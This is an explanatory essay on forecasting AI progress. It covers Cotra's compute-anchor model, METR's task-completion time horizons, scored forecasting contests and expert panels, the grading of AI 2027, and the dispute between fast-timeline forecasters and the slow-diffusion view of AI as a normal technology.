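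Cotra's main evidence for how fast methods improve was a study of programs that label photographs. By 2019, the best programs needed 44 times less computing to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a simple benchmark. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

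By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of her model in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's version and got 2030.

#### The arguments over the anchors

Yudkowsky rejected the method because he saw no reason to trust the anchors and expected someone to discover a new kind of AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten judges that nobody had made such a discovery by 2026, and that progress had come mainly from computing and steady improvements in method, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that the date would be earlier than Cotra's, because either the existing approach would work soon or someone would find another. He was probably right about the earlier date, although it was the existing approach that sped up.

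The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the long report mostly repackaged one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. That turned out not to matter much, but nostalgebraist also noticed that little evidence supported the figure for improvements in methods. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organization Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for such figures instead of ranges. He seems to have been right, since the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

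Crox's result corrects the growth rates, which people can measure, but leaves the anchors unchanged. Nobody has been able to test the anchors, so the result does not confirm the 2030 date. Faster growth makes the anchors matter less. If the requirement is ten times too low, the date moves by almost two years at Cotra's growth rate but by only one year at the measured rate. However, the anchors differed by far more than a factor of ten.

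### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra's model measures what goes into training a system. METR measures what the trained system can do, and expresses the result in working time.

METR begins by timing people on its tasks. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, METR uses the geometric mean, two hours, as the task's length. If nobody finishes it, a researcher or an expert estimates the length.

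A model then tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

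*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025. It had a 50 percent horizon of about 55 minutes, and an 80 percent horizon of about 20 minutes. Those two points determine the rest of the curve:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 50% |
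| 4 hours | 12% |

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple explanation for this pattern. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute a task would take a human, its success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 55 minutes should then have an 80 percent horizon of about 18 minutes, close to the measured 20.

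A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work before it needs help. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The model has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

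METR's human testers had never seen the software before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. A colleague who wrote the software might finish the same task much sooner.

### From one hour to a working month

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if the trend continued and applied to real software work, AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. A working month is about 167 hours, or 182 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. Reaching it would take 7.5 doublings, or about four years and five months at seven months each.

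The chart of this trend became famous. The AI Futures Project, which writes AI forecasts, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

Progress then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (4.5 months) in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the doubling time was 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that a program can score.

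Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.8 doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, that averages about 4.2 months per doubling, compared with METR's 3.6. The figures differ because this calculation uses only two points, while METR fits a line through many models, and that line need not pass through either point. METR also plots each model at its release date, so if the 27-hour model came out two months before the report, the average falls to 3.8 months.

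The two points also come from different sets of tasks. If the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same length, the one-hour model would have scored less than an hour on them, and true growth was faster than this average.

Going from 27 hours to 167 takes another 2.6 doublings:

| Doubling time | Time needed | Month-long tasks, half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 9 months | around September 2027 |
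| 7 months | about 18 months | around June 2028 |

Even the slower rate gives a date more than a year earlier than the original forecast, because progress is already ahead of what that forecast predicted.

An employer would probably want a system that succeeds more than half the time. If the 80 percent horizon is still about a third of the 50 percent one, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model would need a 50 percent horizon of about 460 hours to complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time. Reaching that would take about five months longer at the faster rate and ten months longer at the slower one.

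### Too few long tasks

Like MMLU before it, METR's test became too easy to distinguish the best models. In early 2026 it had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. By May METR was warning that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra counted only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

With so few long tasks, small decisions about the analysis have large effects. When METR (2026) left out the tasks that were publicly available online, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, so the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

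When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only turned failures into successes. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve that also falls slowly on long tasks. Without them, the fitted curve was steeper, and the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

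The task lengths are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest task lengths are probably overestimates, because the highest values in a set of noisy measurements tend to be too high.

METR and its defenders can reply that most of these errors affect the horizon much more than its growth. If every task is half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is half as long, but the doubling time stays the same and the date for month-long tasks comes one doubling time later. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by varying the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may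 have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, and the published data are not enough to rule that out.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the growth before 2025 look less impressive, but it can't explain the acceleration since then, because the best models were already past 30 minutes.

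Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. METR compared a straight line, steady doubling, and ever-faster doubling, and found that steady doubling best fit the data up to March 2025. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data can't settle the question. Curves that fit past data about equally well can give forecasts that differ by years.

### Changing the tasks

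When a test becomes saturated, METR adds longer tasks, but then part of any change in the horizon may come from the new tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its task set by about a third in January and remeasured 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new horizons were within the old margins of error, so the enlargement had little effect on the trend.

The November change was larger, and it made both Cotra's January forecast and the forecast of over 100 hours that replaced it in March impossible to score.

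Long tasks are also expensive to prepare, since METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each. According to a comment in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the incomplete set of human times for the original tasks had already taken several researcher-years to collect.

Cotra also questions whether very long tasks exist in the same sense as short ones. A team can divide most year-long projects into pieces that take weeks, but it can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. If every long project can be divided this way, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could do projects of any size by managing one another. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole. But to the extent that it does, models will be able to do more than the trend predicts.

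### Tasks a program can score

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the time horizon may be growing fastest on the kind of work that AI companies find easiest to train for. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs a set of checks.

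In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task their models could complete in real research work. At 80 percent success, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A constant gap of that size would delay a forecast but not invalidate it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. METR makes a similar point about other subjects, where it found different horizons but similar exponential growth. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the one on the chart between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, but if the gap keeps widening, the chart's doubling time does not apply to real research. The weak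 results on judgment in METR's November tests suggest that Naam is at least partly right.

### Limits on computing

All these trends depend on companies using more computing each year. Epoch AI measured growth of 3.6 times a year, which would multiply the total by about 600 in five years. Cheaper chips can cover only part of that, so companies have to keep spending much more, which they can't do forever. Some of the recent acceleration also came from moving computing into reinforcement learning, which started with a small share. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning computing can grow only as fast as the total.

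One reply is that better methods have lately contributed almost as much to AI progress as extra computing, and that AI can now help find them. Early in November, METR published a study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this strong evidence for earlier dates. Some economists had argued that extra research labor would achieve little without more computing for experiments. A doubling would rule out the strongest version of that view.

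But Davidson thinks a shortage of computing could still slow progress later. Researchers may also need to train larger models before they can discover some improvements, in which case methods would improve more slowly as growth in computing slowed.

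## Forecasts scored against results, and the dispute over the next decade, 2021 to 2026

From 2021, several organizers collected probability forecasts of the next year's AI test scores and compared them with the results. These forecasts could be checked quickly, unlike a forecast that human-level machines will arrive in 2060, which nobody can check yet.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed the usual way to score a probability in 1950. Write the probability as a number from 0 to 1, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The Brier score is the average over all of a person's forecasts:

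$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

- $N$ is the number of forecasts.
- $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$.
- $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

A scoring rule is called proper if people get their best average score by stating what they believe. Under one such rule, a forecaster who gives a train a 70 percent chance of being late receives a penalty of 0.09 if it is late and 0.49 if it is on time. If 70 percent of such trains are late, her penalty will average 0.21. It would average 0.30 if she said the trains were certain to be late, and 0.25 if she said 50 percent.

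The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling cases apart, which calibration does not. If 30 of 100 trains run late, someone who gives every train a 30 percent chance scores 0.21. A better forecaster might sort the trains into two groups:

| Stated chance of being late | Trains | Number late | Penalty for each late train | Penalty for each on time | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
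| 90% | 20 | 18 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| 15% | 80 | 12 | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 10.2 |

The penalties add up to 12, for a score of 0.12, although the second forecaster is no better calibrated than the first.

For a quantity such as a test score, one can also look at where the result falls in the forecaster's range.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group at Berkeley had worked on MMLU, started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four tests each June until 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best program then scored 6.9 percent. Forecasters competed on Hypermind, which pays people according to a proper scoring rule. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

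| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Labeling photographs altered to fool a program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' ranges. The forecasters had expected a score above 50 percent on MATH by 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, but models reached that score three years early.

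Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the failure. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Its members gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50 percent in 2026. Eli Lifland, another experienced forecaster, called his own MATH prediction "quite poor" and thought a wider range would probably not have fixed it.

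The size of the MATH error also depended on luck. Google announced the 50.3 percent result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, when the record was about 7 percent, the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters' more serious mistake was to treat a jump like this as almost impossible. A reader of Steinhardt's article pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had gone from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the test's publication. Forecasters who had looked up a few such cases would have given a much wider range.

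Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that MATH accuracy reached 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give about 74 percent. GPT-4 then scored 86.4 percent.

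Steinhardt ranked the users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, about level with himself and put Hypermind last. He was judging his own forecasts as well as theirs, and the ranking was based on only two questions. Still, he had published his reasoning in advance, and most of the improvements he listed did happen. The main thing he forgot was that larger models would also be trained on more text.

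### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran a much broader tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and the rest were superforecasters, people with proven records on mostly geopolitical questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to come due, including four on how well AI would do in tests and contests.

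| What AI achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 percent for the Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, gives a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' 8.6 percent gives 0.84. Both groups would have done far better with a forecast of 50 percent, which gives 0.25. Their scores are close, although the experts thought the event almost four times as likely.

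Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than forecast. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and climate experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

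Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it showed no advantage over continuing the trend.

General intelligence can arrive at most once, so forecasters cannot be judged on a track record of predicting it. The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would instead show whose views of the distant future deserve more trust. It found almost no correlation between that accuracy and people's estimates of the risks by 2100, so the method has not yet shown whom to believe.

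### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

In 2025 the institute began surveying a panel every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys.

One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days each. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Of the experts, 23 percent expected a score of 90 percent or more by then. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel, forecast 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, according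 to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts against what happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thought a reader would have done well by expecting what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

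| Forecast for the end of 2026, unless stated | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming (Todd) | 23% | 53% a year early |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |

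The largest misses were on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which a foundation offers a million dollars each, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled another in November. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Gary Marcus, Lenat's last co-author, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

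The panel had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or greatly help solve, one of these problems by 2040. That forecast gets a fairly good score of 0.16, even though the event came fourteen years before the deadline. A forecast with a distant deadline can score well while giving little idea of when the event will happen.

Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can be as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Both are doublings, so they may take about the same amount of time. He reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected these mistakes at the end of 2025.

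Not all his forecasts were too low. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. He and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by this point, and he says they were right.

### Dates that passed

Company leaders look less accurate in lists of famous predictions. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction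 that radiologists would soon be obsolete.

This small sample deliberately includes the most prominent claims, so it can't show how often company leaders are wrong. It also doesn't contradict Todd. If a leader promises something in six months and it takes eighteen, the promise counts as a miss, but it was still much closer than an expert's forecast of ten years. Anyone making plans needs to know how far off a forecast was, as well as whether it missed.

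The best-documented early forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in 2027 and then speeds up research until the company has superintelligence later that year. The team considered this the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later.

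In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's numbers for 2025 with the real ones. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that events had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

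The grade depended partly on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean pace was 75 percent and the median 84 percent. Their original chart of time horizons also contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the chart, but 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind it.

Other forecasters were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents to a public survey predicted a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes that survey. It was a joint project with the AI Futures Project, and many of the survey questions were chosen to track the future described in *AI 2027*.

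### Whether to correct upward

Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH in 2022, on MMLU in 2022 and 2023, and on FrontierMath in 2026. They should correct for this by expecting more progress than their methods suggest.

These misses are not independent, because one unexpected development can make many forecasts wrong at once. Minerva alone caused most of the forecast error on MATH in 2022. Much of the later error came from progress speeding up in 2024 and staying fast, which raised scores in mathematics and programming together. The dozen or so famous misses may therefore represent only two or three separate surprises, all within five years, which is little evidence of how often such surprises happen.

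In earlier decades, by contrast, Simon, Minsky and Lenat all expected general machine intelligence, or at least a program that could learn for itself, far too soon. Someone in 2005 who corrected for their errors by moving every date later would have been badly wrong about the 2020s.

The size of the correction is also hard to choose. In the summer of 2025 the median expert thought FrontierMath would take more than five years to reach 75 percent, and it took little more than one. The panel later forecast general intelligence for 2050, about 24 years away. Dividing that wait by the same factor of roughly five would give a date around 2031. But a correction based on the forecast for AI use at work would be much smaller, and one based on SWE-bench Verified would move the date later. The record does not show which of these tests most resembles learning every office job.

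Forecasters have better reason to correct their methods than to add a fixed amount to every answer. They can allow for sudden jumps, give the recent trend more weight and stop treating test scores as if they rose in equal steps. Steinhardt made some of these changes after 2022 and Todd did after 2025; both report better results. The changes would raise most forecasts of low test scores but would not affect forecasts of hydrogen prices or the number of working radiologists.

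### What forecasters expect now

The panel answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that costs at most five times as much as human labor and outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

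The question was when most panelists would agree that such a system existed. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that the system arrives before 2100, to which the median member of each group gave an 80 percent chance. For the typical expert, this implies about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent) and about 20 percent by 2039.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) describes two milestones. The first is when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors think this will probably happen in 2027. The second is when AI outperforms top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. They give that a 35 to 65 percent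 chance of happening before 2028.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Median panel expert, spring 2026 | Better than nine in ten professionals at 90% of office tasks | About 20% by 2039 |

The AI Futures Project estimates at least a one-third chance, and perhaps a two-thirds chance, of reaching the harder milestone within just over a year, while the panel's typical expert estimates about a one-fifth chance of reaching the easier one within thirteen years. Differences in definitions can't explain this gap, which would be larger if both were forecasting the same milestone.

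The panel has also changed its mind slowly. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 the following spring. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, but was still slightly lower than the experts'. Both surveys took place before the mathematical results of the autumn.

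In the same spring survey, the median expert expected the best 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while people were still answering the survey, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

On average, panelists expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid." The first version of the 2025 paper mistakenly presented this much-quoted figure as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem, as described in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

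### The argument for a few years

People who expect broadly superhuman systems soon rely on three premises. They expect capabilities to keep improving at about the recent rate. They think AI will speed up AI research, and that the resulting better AI will speed it up further. They also expect systems that master research to master other intellectual work soon afterwards.

The 2026 scores mostly support the first premise. The main evidence for the second is METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the part of the scenario that matters most to its later events.

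This single estimate changed their forecasts a lot. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance of the first milestone before 2029, and even in the fastest version of their model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was below 4 percent. The model may have been wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, though some of these extrapolations relied on staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them.

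Their forecasts have moved in both directions. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, later than in the scenario. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it to the middle of 2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. One reason was that a new model had impressed Kokotajlo, and he had cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. It is sensible to revise a forecast on new evidence, but the forecast date can't be much more certain than the judgment about the necessary horizon on which it depends.

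The third premise has mixed support. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Its score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

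That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months on work that people judge by its overall quality, which weakens the objection that AI is improving only where a program can check the answer. But the best model still fell short of the professional on most projects. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and a clear end, while a clerk's job includes noticing problems nobody has described and getting better at the work over the years. The tests of continual learning showed that models still depend largely on notes to improve with experience.

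The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues argue for such a slowdown because they expect systems that they think companies are not ready to control. If governments or companies followed their advice, the forecast could no longer be scored.

### The argument for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and getting those products adopted in workplaces. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so rapid progress in methods need not lead to rapid adoption. Narayanan is also one of many co-authors on the expert panel's first paper.

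Narayanan and Kapoor's historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one. The large gains came after they had rearranged their buildings, machines and work around many small motors, which took decades. They expect hospitals, courts and banks to be especially slow to adopt AI, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators want evidence of safety.

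They also argue that tests exaggerate how useful a model is. GPT-4's high score on the bar exam was weak evidence that it could practice law, because a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Hinton's forecast about radiologists overlooked a similar gap. A program that reads scans well does only part of a radiologist's job, and a hospital has to decide who is responsible when the program misses a tumor.

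The economic evidence up to October 2026 mostly fits their view. AI had solved famous mathematical problems but had not greatly affected growth or employment. At the end of 2025 people used it for 5.7 percent of their work tasks, more than most forecasters had expected but still a small share. Rising sales show that customers are adopting AI quickly, though a company can buy a tool long before it reorganizes its work around it.

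The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients paid for, so its results are harder to dismiss as unlike real work than exam scores are. If agents can deliver finished work, customers may not need to reorganize much, because hiring an agent for a project would resemble hiring a freelancer. This could shorten the adoption stage for work that companies already outsource. It would help less with work inside a hospital, where the difficulties are law, trust and coordination with other people.

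The diffusion argument is weakest inside the AI companies, because they build the tools, face few rules about using them in their own research, and can reorganize that research as they like. AI could therefore transform AI research while most workplaces change slowly. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy for several years, and the AI Futures Project would be right about the systems' capabilities.

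Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect systems better than top experts at everything to find ways around slow institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence alone does not give a system permission to act, or the experience that comes only from acting in the world. For example, a system that designs a drug in an afternoon still has to wait for patients to take it to learn whether it works.
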